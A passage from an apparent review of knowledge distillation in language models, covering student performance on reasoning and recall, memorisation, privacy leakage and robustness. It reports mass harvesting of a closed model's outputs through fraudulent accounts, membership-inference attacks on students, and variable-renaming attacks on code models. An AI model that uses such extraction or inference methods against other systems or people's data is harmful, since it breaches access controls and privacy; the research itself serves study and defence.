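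Several differences could explain why R1's students did so much better than the ChatGPT imitations, and no experiment separates them. R1's students started from better base models. They also had more text. Even at a modest thousand tokens each, 800,000 samples would come to 800 million tokens, five times the largest set of ChatGPT conversations. And R1's samples contain the reasoning as well as the answer. A student learns to predict every intermediate step and can reuse those steps on other problems, whereas a stated fact has no steps to reuse. In Meta's mid-training experiment, the teacher also improved reasoning but not recall.

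The two results are compatible. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation improved performance on tasks that were common in the training data, and DeepSeek tested its students mostly on mathematics and programming, which R1's training had emphasised. The base model mattered again. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.0 on AIME, below the 72.6 of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, although it was three points ahead in science.

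### An unfamiliar task in program analysis

Testing the students on a task that R1's training probably did not cover helps show whether they had become better at reasoning in general. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (Koh, Noller and colleagues, 2025) used a task from software engineering, which is to work out what input makes a program run slowest. Some versions of the sorting algorithm QuickSort, for instance, are slowest on a list that is already sorted. For a list of three numbers, an analysis tool would express this as a logical formula stating that the first number is no larger than the second and the second no larger than the third.

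Such tools examine the possible paths through a program, and the number of paths can double with each additional input, reaching about a billion at 30 inputs. Koh and colleagues therefore showed language models the correct formulas for several small inputs and asked for the formula at a larger size. They prepared 671 such problems from 20 Java programs and used a solver, a program that checks logic, to decide whether each model's formula was logically equivalent to the correct one. The scores below are averages of three trials.

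| Size | Student of R1 | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17.1% | 23.2% |
| 14B | 36.1% | 46.6% |
| 32B | 50.8% | 69.9% |

The right-hand column gives the scores of ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. It omits the teacher's scores because Koh and colleagues did not test R1. At every size, the model trained on R1's answers scored lower than the ordinary model, and the gap grew with size to 19 points. On AIME, however, the 32B student had outscored a 32B model trained by reinforcement learning by 26 points.

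Koh and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's training. DeepSeek had not trained R1 to write long formulas in a strict notation, so its 800,000 samples could teach the students little about it. They suggest that distillation encourages students to imitate the surface of the teacher's output rather than develop general skills. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A lack of relevant examples would explain why the students failed to improve on the ordinary models, but not why they did worse.

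The reason may be that the two kinds of model went through different fine-tuning. Alibaba's instruction training probably included a lot of practice at producing output in an exact format, and R1's samples may have included less. The students' long reasoning may also have hurt them. Koh and colleagues did not limit the length of answers, but they note that models have their own limits, and that long reasoning can reach them before the model finishes the formula. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, got the highest score, 88.4%, so writing out reasoning was not a handicap in itself.

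Koh and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning, using the solver's verdicts as the reward, and its score rose from 9.8% to 41.1%. That is higher than the 14B student's score, and they take it as a sign that training on feedback develops skills that transfer. But the small model had trained on 17,700 problems of this general kind, while R1's students had trained on none, so the comparison mostly shows that practice on similar problems helps.

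### A loss with no cut in size

A student might do badly on unfamiliar problems because it is too small to store the teacher's knowledge. Self-distillation rules out this explanation because the teacher and the student are copies of the same model. The teacher is given extra information, usually the correct solution to the problem, and the student learns to match the teacher's answers without that information.

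In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research, KAIST and Seoul National University found that self-distillation can make a model worse at mathematics. They first measured how putting the solution in a model's prompt changes what it writes. They gave the 7B student of R1 a hundred problems that it could solve only some of the time. Without the solution, it got 30% right and wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer, including about 180 words that express doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". With the solution, it got 98% right in about 1,900 tokens and used nine such words, about a third as many per token.

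Next, they fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. One copy trained on answers the model had written unaided, and another on answers it had written after being shown the solution.

| Test | Before | Trained on unaided answers | Trained on answers written with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
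| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

Although every training answer was correct, the second copy lost more than half of its accuracy on the hardest tests. Kim and colleagues argue that a writer who knows the solution has no reason to hesitate or look for mistakes. A student model that copies this confident style stops checking its work, which it needs to do because it won't be given the solution.

The answers written with the solution in view were also about six times shorter, so learning to write briefly may have hurt the student, regardless of tone. To isolate the effect of expressed doubt, the researchers ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on ten of the doubting words. Accuracy fell less than under self-distillation, but the answers got shorter here too. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper from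 an overlapping team, reports fine-tuning two models on 800 of their own correct solutions with the doubt suppressed. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one model fell from four correct answers to two (13.3% to 6.7%) and the other from five to one (16.7% to 3.3%). Accuracy fell in all the experiments, but it remains unclear how much of the drop comes from suppressing doubt and how much from shortening the answers.

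Kim and colleagues also tested the form of self-distillation that other groups had recommended, in which the student writes its own answer and the copy that is given the solution supplies the probabilities to match at each token. Trained this way, R1's 7B student lost about 40% of its accuracy on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023. The drop was smaller when the copy was given only the final write-up, without the reasoning behind it, which gave it less of an advantage over the student. Reinforcement learning on the same problems slightly improved the model on both tests.

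Kim and colleagues examined the data behind earlier reports that self-distillation beats reinforcement learning. One dataset had 2,400 chemistry questions of only six types, and another had 131 programming problems used for both training and testing. A model that repeatedly sees the same few kinds of problem can learn a short, confident routine for them. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems in the training set, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with up to 128 problems but fell behind reinforcement learning at 512. On unseen competition problems, the model did worst after training on the smallest sets, and even after training on 14,000 problems it scored lower than it had before training.

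Their "out-of-distribution" tests are still mathematics, so a new subject might show larger or different losses. Ordinary distillation could carry a similar risk. A large teacher often has the answer from the start and writes confidently, and a small student may copy that confidence without the knowledge behind it, as the ChatGPT imitations did. Gudibande and colleagues warned that training a model to state facts it has not learned may teach it to guess. R1's samples may have been a good choice partly because they include hesitation.

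### Learning from the student's own answers

A student that trains on the teacher's text sees only situations that the teacher got itself into. When it later makes a mistake of its own in the middle of a solution, it may have no experience of recovering. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers while the teacher scores each token. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* uses a version in which the training signal for a token is

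$$\log p_{\text{teacher}} - \log p_{\text{student}}$$

Training makes the token more likely if this signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the student wrote "life" in the example about the beginning of a beautiful day. The student gave the word a probability of 0.15 and the teacher gives it 0.26, so the signal is +0.55. For "day", the student's probability is 0.80 and the teacher's is 0.71, so the signal is −0.12. The teacher doesn't have to write an answer, but the developer needs the teacher's probabilities.

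The experiments in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* suggest that students learn a way of reasoning from this signal, not the answers to particular problems. They compared three training sets of 25,000 mathematics problems: one that the teacher had solved on all four attempts, one that it had solved on none, and a random mixture. All three produced almost equally good students, but if students were learning answers, the problems that the teacher always got wrong should have been useless. Even training on grade-school problems gave more than 80% of the improvement on competition mathematics that the usual training set gave.

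As with transfer between subjects, the skill transferred better when teacher and student had the same origin, meaning that both were made by further training the same base model. Students trained only on short English problems also improved on Chinese problems and on long chains of linked problems. They came close to the teacher's level on all of these when the teacher shared their origin. They improved less when it didn't, and one student with such a teacher hardly improved on the long chains. That teacher, a 14-billion-parameter model, was clearly stronger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher that shared the student's origin, yet it produced a much weaker student.

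This result is less encouraging for somebody who wants a smaller model, because the teachers that passed on their skills so widely were no larger than their students. Each shared a base model with its student, and two models from the same base have the same number of parameters unless one has been pruned. The larger teachers in these comparisons, which are the relevant case for ordinary distillation, influenced their students mostly on problems close to the training problems. A pruned student such as NVIDIA's Minitron might get some of the benefit of a shared origin while being smaller, but *Every Coin Has Two Sides* did not test one.

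Wide transfer also includes the teacher's weaknesses. One teacher, JustRL, was good at mathematics but worse at science than its student. After on-policy distillation from it, the student's science score fell below where it had started, even when all the training problems were mathematical. In an experiment with two teachers, one for mathematics and another for science and following instructions, giving more of the problems to the mathematics teacher lowered the student's scores in science, programming and following instructions towards that teacher's lower level. A developer can't limit what a closely related teacher passes on by choosing the subject of the training problems.

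*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) measured transfer directly in a small experiment with models that read images. It trained a student on questions about charts, with a larger 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher, and tested the student on two unfamiliar sets of chart questions.

| Test | Student before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
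| CharXiv | 25.8 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 41.2 |
| ChartQAPro | 27.6 | 32.4 | 31.7 | 40.6 |

With 300 training questions, on-policy distillation closed about 18% of the gap on the first test and 32% on the second. Ordinary fine-tuning did about equally well, with differences within the margin of error. More training questions might have produced a larger gain. A student with a 32-billion-parameter teacher came much closer to its teacher's score on the kind of chart question it had trained on, with 81.2% to the teacher's 85.8%.

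### How much closed models' answers have helped rivals

The largest attempts to learn from another model's answers have taken place inside companies, which rarely publish details. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that competitors can use distillation to acquire powerful abilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. If that were true of general ability, it would contradict what Gudibande and colleagues found.

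Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, tried to estimate the benefit in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He considers DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges too few to have had more than a negligible effect. Moonshot had 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax had 13 million. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, these two together total about 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could have meaningfully improved their models' fine-tuning. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of such data.

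Lambert's estimate is at least a thousand times the largest ChatGPT collection that Gudibande and colleagues used, so developers may now be able to collect answers on a scale that those researchers thought impractical in 2023. But Anthropic reports that Moonshot and MiniMax mostly sought help with programming, tool use and computer tasks. This is closer to the narrow imitation that worked in 2023 than to the broad imitation that failed. Lambert also expects the benefits to be uneven, with large gains in areas where a developer has little training data of its own.

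Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that developers mainly use a closed model's answers early in fine-tuning, to start off behaviours such as step-by-step reasoning. The answers are most useful when a model moves into a new field, such as research-level physics, where the developer needs some good initial examples. The long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning that follows accounts for a growing part of the final performance. Reinforcement learning relies on the model's own attempts, so another model's answers cannot replace them. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes such answers as an efficient way to start a model reasoning, but far from the main cause of Chinese developers' progress.

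These are informed opinions, and nobody has published the experiment that would settle the matter, in which a developer trains the same model with and without a rival's answers. When US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in autumn 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures did not quantify its role in China's wider AI sector. ByteDance seems to have thought that the benefit was real. Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026) reports that the company's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models, even though he accepted that this meant slower progress.

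Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers of open reasoning models have had trouble improving their results by switching to stronger teachers, and smaller teachers have often worked better. This resembles the capacity gap that Apple's researchers found when students trained on a teacher's probabilities, although here the student sees only text. A rival may therefore gain less from access to the best closed model than the model's test scores would suggest.

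## Tests of factual recall and memorised text

Distilled students have tended to keep reasoning better than facts. This section distinguishes general skill with language, such as parsing a question or working through a sum, from specific facts, such as the year a museum opened, and from text memorised word for word, such as a licence notice that the model can continue exactly from its opening line. A model can hold a fact without having memorised any sentence that states it, and it can reproduce a passage without being able to answer questions about it.

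### How much storage a fact needs

A model can use the same skill on many inputs, as when it applies one procedure for addition to every sum, but a fact helps only with questions about that fact. If a museum could have opened in any of about 500 years, identifying the right one takes about 9 bits (2⁹ = 512). Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that better training cannot reduce this number by much, because nothing else the model knows implies the answer.

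Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual information a model can store. They invented biographies for up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. Because they drew these details at random, they could calculate how much information each biography contained. A birth date with 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and a whole biography takes about 47, not counting the name. They trained models from scratch on these biographies, written in varied wording, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored.

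In one study, models of every size and shape tested stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it presented each fact only 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, the facts about one invented person take up about 23 parameters, and a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. The researchers estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

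*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a somewhat different estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the capacity to store facts grew in proportion to model size between 30 million and 500 million parameters. If that proportion holds for larger models, a student a tenth the size of its teacher can store a tenth as many facts, however it is trained.

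Few real students are likely to be near this limit. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk text with every useful one, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge, even though they saw each useful fact 100 times. Putting a marker similar to a web address in front of the useful passages reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. A small student trained on ordinary web text may therefore have room for many facts it never learned.

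Allen-Zhu and Li also measured how quantization affects capacity. Their models lost no knowledge when each parameter was stored in 8 bits, but storing it in 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. So a model with half as many parameters, stored in 8 bits each, would take the same memory as the 4-bit model and could hold about 40% more facts. They tried only one method of quantization, and others may lose less.

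### Common and rare facts

Li used 1,400 questions to test how recall depends on model size. The questions are sorted into seven tiers, from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Many of the harder ones ask when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li assigned each question to a tier according to the smallest of six reference models that answered it correctly, then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

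| Tier | Smallest reference model that answered correctly | Points lost for a tenfold cut in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most common) | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | 14 |
| 3 | 32 billion | 28 |
| 4 | 235 billion | 30 |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 8 |
| 7 (most obscure) | None | 2 |

Cutting a model's size has little effect on its recall of the most common and most obscure facts, because nearly all models know the former and hardly any know the latter. This pattern follows partly from how Li sorted the questions, since a tier 3 question is by definition one that a 32-billion-parameter model got right and a 7.6-billion one got wrong. The overall trend depends less on the sorting. Across all seven tiers, a tenfold cut in size lowers the score by about 16 points, so the eightfold cut from Mistral Small 3.1 to Ministral 3 3B would lower it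 by about 14. Ministral scored 20 points lower than Mistral Small on TriviaQA and 12.5 points lower on Natural Questions. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that distillation did not prevent the usual loss from a cut in size.

Recall depends on how often text states the particular fact, and a famous subject does not guarantee that. A well-known bridge may appear in thousands of documents, few of which mention when it opened. For the most prominent places and institutions in Li's test, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47% of the time. For the obscure ones, the two rates were closer, at 30% and 26%.

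Newer training methods have barely improved factual recall. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that accuracy at a given size rose by about 0.1 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. On the GPQA science questions, which depend more on reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Some of the small models released in this period were distilled, including members of Google's Gemma family. Distillation has therefore probably helped raise the skill of small models much more than the number of facts they hold, although the trend also includes models that were not distilled.

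### Closed-book tests of distilled students

The Meta experiment on mid-training, by He and colleagues, tests recall directly because it had a same-size baseline. It used three closed-book tests, in which a model must answer from memory: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, whose short factual questions are much harder.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before the extra training | 52.5 | 21.0 | 8.0 |
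| Baseline after the extra training | 56.7 | 25.5 | 8.7 |
| Student of the 7B teacher | 53.9 | 24.7 | 8.4 |
| Student of the 13B teacher | 54.2 | 24.7 | 8.1 |
| One of these two teachers | 75.8 | 38.1 | 10.6 |

The extra training raised the baseline's TriviaQA score by 4.2 points and that of the 7B teacher's student by only 1.4. The students closed none of the gap to the teacher on any of the three tests, and on TriviaQA they fell significantly behind the baseline. The student scored 79% as high as the teacher on SimpleQA, compared with 71% on TriviaQA. But SimpleQA is less informative, because the teacher itself answered few questions correctly and so the student had less knowledge to lose.

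He and colleagues also split the questions into fifths by how uncertain the 7B teacher was about the first token of the answer. After ordinary pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, the small model produced that token for 67% of the questions in the fifth where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the fifth where the teacher was least certain. A teacher is usually surest of what its training text repeated most, so these groups roughly correspond to common and rare facts. In separate runs that trained students from scratch, distillation beat ordinary training on the facts the teacher was surer of, but the advantage disappeared as the teacher's uncertainty grew. By mid-training, the student had learned most of the easier facts.

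The equations behind the mixed loss explain why an uncertain teacher holds the student back. At a temperature of 1, the strength with which training raises the student's score for the correct token is

$$(1-\alpha)(1-p_S) + \alpha\,(p_T - p_S)$$

where *p_S* and *p_T* are the probabilities that the student and teacher give that token. Suppose that the student gives an obscure surname a probability of 0.02 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The ordinary loss pushes with a strength of 0.98, but the mixed loss at α = 0.5 pushes with only 0.51. If the teacher had given the name 0.90, the push would have been 0.93. The mixed loss also stops pushing sooner. It balances when *p_S* reaches (1 − α) + α*p_T*, which is 0.53 with the uncertain teacher and 0.95 with the confident one.

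Distillation can improve reasoning without reducing factual recall. He and colleagues' best student learned from the teacher only on its most confident tokens. A variant trained on the teacher's top choice for those tokens, instead of its full probabilities, scored 57.9 on TriviaQA, slightly above the baseline, and averaged 38.3 on reasoning, compared with the baseline's 26.1. Its reasoning average was about 6 points lower than that of the student trained on the full probabilities.

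Later training also reduces factual recall. After the same instruction training, the baseline's TriviaQA score fell from 56.7 to 53.3, while the student of the 7B teacher fell from 53.9 to 51.9. The student then scored slightly higher than the baseline on the other two tests. So the gap narrowed because the baseline's recall fell further, and neither model recalled more facts than before.

### Making up the loss with documents

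A developer can give a model the missing facts by searching a collection of documents and putting the relevant passages in the prompt. The model then has to understand those passages instead of recalling the facts. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* recommends this method, on the grounds that models of ordinary size cannot memorise all public facts.

*NanoKnow* (2026) tested several sizes of nanochat, a small open model, on factual questions, with and without a passage from the model's own pretraining text that contained the answer. Larger versions recalled more. Every version improved greatly with the passage, and the smaller ones gained more in relative terms, partly because the same gain is a larger fraction of a low starting score. These gains are a best case, since a real search engine has to find the right passage first.

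Nanochat is not a distilled model, but another of He and colleagues' tests bears on how well a student can use documents. DROP gives the model a paragraph and asks questions that require it to count, compare or calculate from what the paragraph states. The baseline scored 29.8, the student of the 7B teacher scored 41.9, and the teacher whose recall scores appear in the table above scored 59.2. Distillation closed about 41% of the gap to that teacher, even though it had worsened the same student's recall. It seems to pass on the ability to use a supplied text, which retrieval depends on, much better than it passes on facts, which retrieval can supply. Small distilled models can also do much of the searching, as the tests of rerankers and embedding models showed.

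Neither study measured how much of the recall gap between a student and its teacher remains when both can consult the same documents. The gap should shrink a lot for questions that a single passage answers. It would probably shrink less when the model needs background knowledge to recognise which passage is relevant, or when the answer depends on facts spread across many documents.

### Passages remembered word for word

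Developers usually want a student model to know facts but not to recite its training text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured how distillation affects memorisation of training text. They fine-tuned Pythia 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, on a million passages from the web collection FineWeb. They then trained two 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models on the same passages, one to match the larger model's probabilities and the other, a baseline, with the ordinary loss.

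To test memory, the researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and let it continue, always choosing its most probable next token. They counted the passage as memorised only if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. Of the million passages, the teacher had memorised 0.333% (about 3,300), the baseline 0.170% (about 1,700) and the student 0.071% (about 700). The researchers repeated the test with two other model families.

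| Family (teacher and student size) | Memorised by teacher | Memorised by baseline | Memorised by student | Teacher's perplexity on new text | Baseline's perplexity | Student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (12B, 1.4B) | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 15.7 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| OLMo-2 (7B, 1B) | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% | 26.3 | 34.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen-3 (8B, 1.7B) | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% | 23.5 | 33.2 | 25.7 |

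In every model family, the student memorised less than half as much as the baseline and predicted new text better. Borkar and colleagues report that the student recovers 78% of the teacher's advantage on new text. Measured by perplexity, this holds for OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, but the Pythia student recovers only 19%.

The larger share may also overstate the benefit of distillation. The OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 baselines trained on the same million passages five times with the ordinary loss, which encourages a model to fit those passages too closely and predict others worse. Stopping earlier would probably have improved the baselines on both measures. In Lu and Liu's experiments, where the students learned from 50 billion tokens of text, a strong teacher closed only about an eighth of the in-domain gap.

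The student had also memorised fewer passages than the Pythia baseline when near-matches were counted instead of exact ones (502 against 1,104). In a small check with pretraining, the teacher had memorised 1.57% of the passages, the baseline 0.27% and the student 0.06%.

Most of what the Pythia student memorised was easy to memorise. The teacher and the baseline had both memorised 676 of its 706 passages. These 676 were mostly repetitive text that compresses well. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. Students in the other model families inherited more. The Qwen-3 student memorised some 700 passages that its teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. These made up about 27% of all the passages the student memorised, but less than 3% of those it could have inherited from the teacher alone.

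The cause resembles the one that slowed factual recall. The ordinary loss pushes the probability of the real next token towards 1 even when the context gives little basis for predicting it, and Borkar and colleagues found that the baseline had memorised hundreds of passages while remaining quite uncertain about them. A student trained on probabilities can learn a flatter distribution when it cannot match its teacher. Raising the temperature reduced memorisation further.

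Borkar and colleagues prompted the teacher with the start of each passage, collected its continuations and trained another student on them. This student also memorised 0.07% of the original passages, but 50 of those were passages that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 for the student trained on probabilities. Any training data the teacher recites becomes part of the student's training text.

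### Traces of a teacher's private data

Borkar and colleagues trained all their models on the same text. A hospital or bank might instead train a teacher on private records, distill it on public text and release only the student, expecting the records to stay private. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They split 11,000 instruction examples in half, fine-tuned a teacher on one half and used six methods to distill it into smaller students on the other.

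They then tried to work out from a student alone whether a given example had been in the teacher's half. These attacks, called membership inference, rely on models usually predicting their training text better than similar text they have not trained on. The researchers scored each attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random private example above a random unused one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

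Every method leaked some information about the teacher's private examples, though the average leak was weak. The average AUC was 0.61 for the largest GPT-2 student and 0.58 for the smallest, while the strongest attack on a student reached 0.83. An attack that wrongly flags 5% of unused examples would identify about 7% of the private ones through the largest GPT-2 student, compared with 5% by guessing. The same kind of attack on the teacher could identify 90%. These teachers had fitted their 5,500 private examples very closely, so students of a teacher trained on billions of documents would probably reveal less about any one document.

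Smaller students leaked less but did worse at their tasks. Among students of Meta's OPT model, cutting the size from 1.3 billion to about 0.1 billion parameters lowered the AUC by 11% and reduced the share of the teacher's performance they kept from 98% to 83%. Training on text that the teacher wrote also gave a high leak rate here, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to private sentences in the teacher's output.

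*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Matthew Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had already tested this risk, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as covering one attack and one distillation method on small models. Borkar and colleagues report that it found students less vulnerable to membership inference at lower temperatures, whereas the students in their own study recited less at higher temperatures. Changing the temperature to reduce one kind of leak may therefore increase the other, and a student that recites no memorised text may still reveal whose records its teacher saw.

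A student can also inherit some of its teacher's mistakes. Li measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to obscure questions that both got wrong. Models from different developers almost never did, while versions built on the same parameters often agreed on more than 30% of such questions. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answers as models from four other developers on 36% to 50% of them, which Li interprets as a sign of heavy training on distilled outputs. These comparisons rest on few questions, so they are suggestive evidence of how a model was trained, not proof.

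### When forgetting is a benefit

It is a benefit when a student can no longer recite somebody's address or a page of a copyrighted book, but forgetting a museum's founding year is a loss for users who ask for it. The loss is worse when the student guesses instead. In Li's test, models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years, for which it is easy to guess a plausible year, but to fewer than 1% of questions about capital cities.

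The distillation loss does not distinguish between a phone number and a founding year. When a model has seen each only once or twice, the preceding words do little to predict the digits of either. A method that makes a student less likely to recite phone numbers will tend to make it slower to learn founding years, unless the developer treats the two differently.

Developers have some control over what a student memorises. Before distillation, Borkar and colleagues could identify nearly all the passages a student would memorise, using only the teacher's perplexity on each passage and how far the text could be compressed. When they removed the 706 passages that the Pythia student had memorised and distilled again, the new student memorised only four others. To keep facts available, a developer can use the ordinary loss wherever the teacher is unsure, repeat important facts often in the training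 text, or supply them through document search. Search also lets the developer correct a fact or delete a private record later without retraining the student.

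## Tests of robustness, calibration and safety behaviour

A student can match its teacher's accuracy but lose other qualities, which Wang argues a single score does not show. Its answer may change when somebody rewords the question. It may also assign high confidence to wrong answers, or comply with a request that the teacher would refuse.

A robust model gives stable answers when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a synonym or a typing error, and stays accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. Researchers measure robustness by accuracy on altered or unfamiliar text and by the attack success rate, the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong after a small change to the input.

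Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Confidence can be the probability a model gives its answer or a figure it states in words. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes asking 11 models how likely each answer to a multiple-choice question was to be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort *n* answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group *b* by its size *n_b*:

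$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model is 90% confident on 60 questions and gets 75% of them right, and is 60% confident on 40 others and gets 55% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Refusal tests measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, usually with another model as the judge. Researchers call this the attack success rate, a name they also use for a different measure in robustness tests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so a full evaluation also counts refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

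Tests of robustness, calibration and safety behaviour also need a baseline of the same size as the student to separate the effect of distillation from the effect of smaller size. When developers distill into a finished model, they can also compare the student with that model before distillation.

### Code models and renamed variables

Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, tested students of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two BERT-like models that analyse programs. The tasks were to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection) and whether a piece of code has a security vulnerability. The students were made with three distillation methods, one of which, Compressor, shrinks CodeBERT from 476 megabytes to 3. Most students were within three percentage points of their teacher's accuracy.

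The researchers then attacked the teachers and the students of the other two methods, AVATAR and MORPH, by renaming variables and functions, which does not change what a program does. The table gives the success rate averaged over three attack methods, counting only programs that the model had classified correctly.

| Model and task | Teacher | AVATAR student | MORPH student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 26% | 56% | 36% |
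| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 42% | 47% | 44% |
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 55% | 90% | 73% |
| GraphCodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 82% | 83% | 88% |

CodeBERT's students were much more vulnerable to attacks than their teacher, while GraphCodeBERT's were only slightly more vulnerable than theirs. In one case distillation seems to have improved robustness, since an attack on clone detection succeeded 56% of the time against GraphCodeBERT but only 44% of the time against its MORPH student.

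Awal and colleagues report that the performance of distilled students drops up to 285% more under adversarial attack than that of their teachers. The largest gap they publish is in clone detection, for a student distilled from CodeBERT with AVATAR. One attack succeeded on 48.6% of the student's correct answers and 16.9% of the teacher's. The student's rate is 2.9 times the teacher's, or 188% higher, so the 285% figure is probably a ratio misreported as an increase.

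They also developed MetaCompress, a set of four checks that compare the teacher's and student's answers to the same unaltered inputs. It found discrepancies of up to 62% between models with almost the same accuracy. The largest was for GraphCodeBERT's AVATAR student on the vulnerability task. On 62% of the inputs where the teacher was at least 90% confident, the student did not give the same answer with at least 90% confidence. In many of these cases the student may have given the same answer but been less sure. That could be an improvement, because the teacher was right only 60.8% of the time on a yes-or-no question. In clone detection, where the teachers were about 97% accurate, students failed the same check on only 3% or 4% of inputs.

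Outright disagreement was less common. Students gave a different answer from their teachers on 29% to 36% of the vulnerability questions and 3% to 7% of the clone questions. Two models with 60% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on about 48% of yes-or-no questions, so the students had learned some of their teachers' particular judgements.

Awal and colleagues attribute the students' fragility to not imitating their teachers deeply enough, but they did not train a small model without a teacher for comparison. A network a tiny fraction of CodeBERT's size might be just as easy to fool however it was trained. The distillation method does seem to matter, because CodeBERT's MORPH students, which also trained on altered code, resisted the attacks better than its AVATAR students.

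### Language inference with a same-size baseline

Stacey and Rei (2023) made the missing comparison in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*. Language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned BERT, with 110 million parameters, on SNLI, a dataset drawn from a single kind of text, and distilled it into a 4.4-million-parameter TinyBERT. They then tested both models on MNLI, which covers ten other kinds of text, including magazine articles and telephone conversations. They averaged the distilled students' results over ten training runs.

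| Test | TinyBERT without a teacher | TinyBERT distilled | BERT teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 78.3 | 80.3 | 90.6 | 17% |
| SNLI-hard (misleading surface cues) | 57.0 | 60.0 | 80.3 | 13% |
| MNLI, first five kinds of text | 54.2 | 55.8 | 75.0 | 8% |
| MNLI, other five kinds | 55.5 | 57.7 | 75.0 | 11% |

Between SNLI and the first MNLI test, the teacher lost 15.6 points of accuracy, the student fine-tuned without a teacher lost 24.0 and the distilled student lost 24.5. The small model was therefore less robust than the large one with or without a teacher, and distillation raised its accuracy a little without making it more robust. TinyBERT, the small model, had already been distilled from BERT during pretraining, so the comparison shows only the effect of a teacher during fine-tuning.

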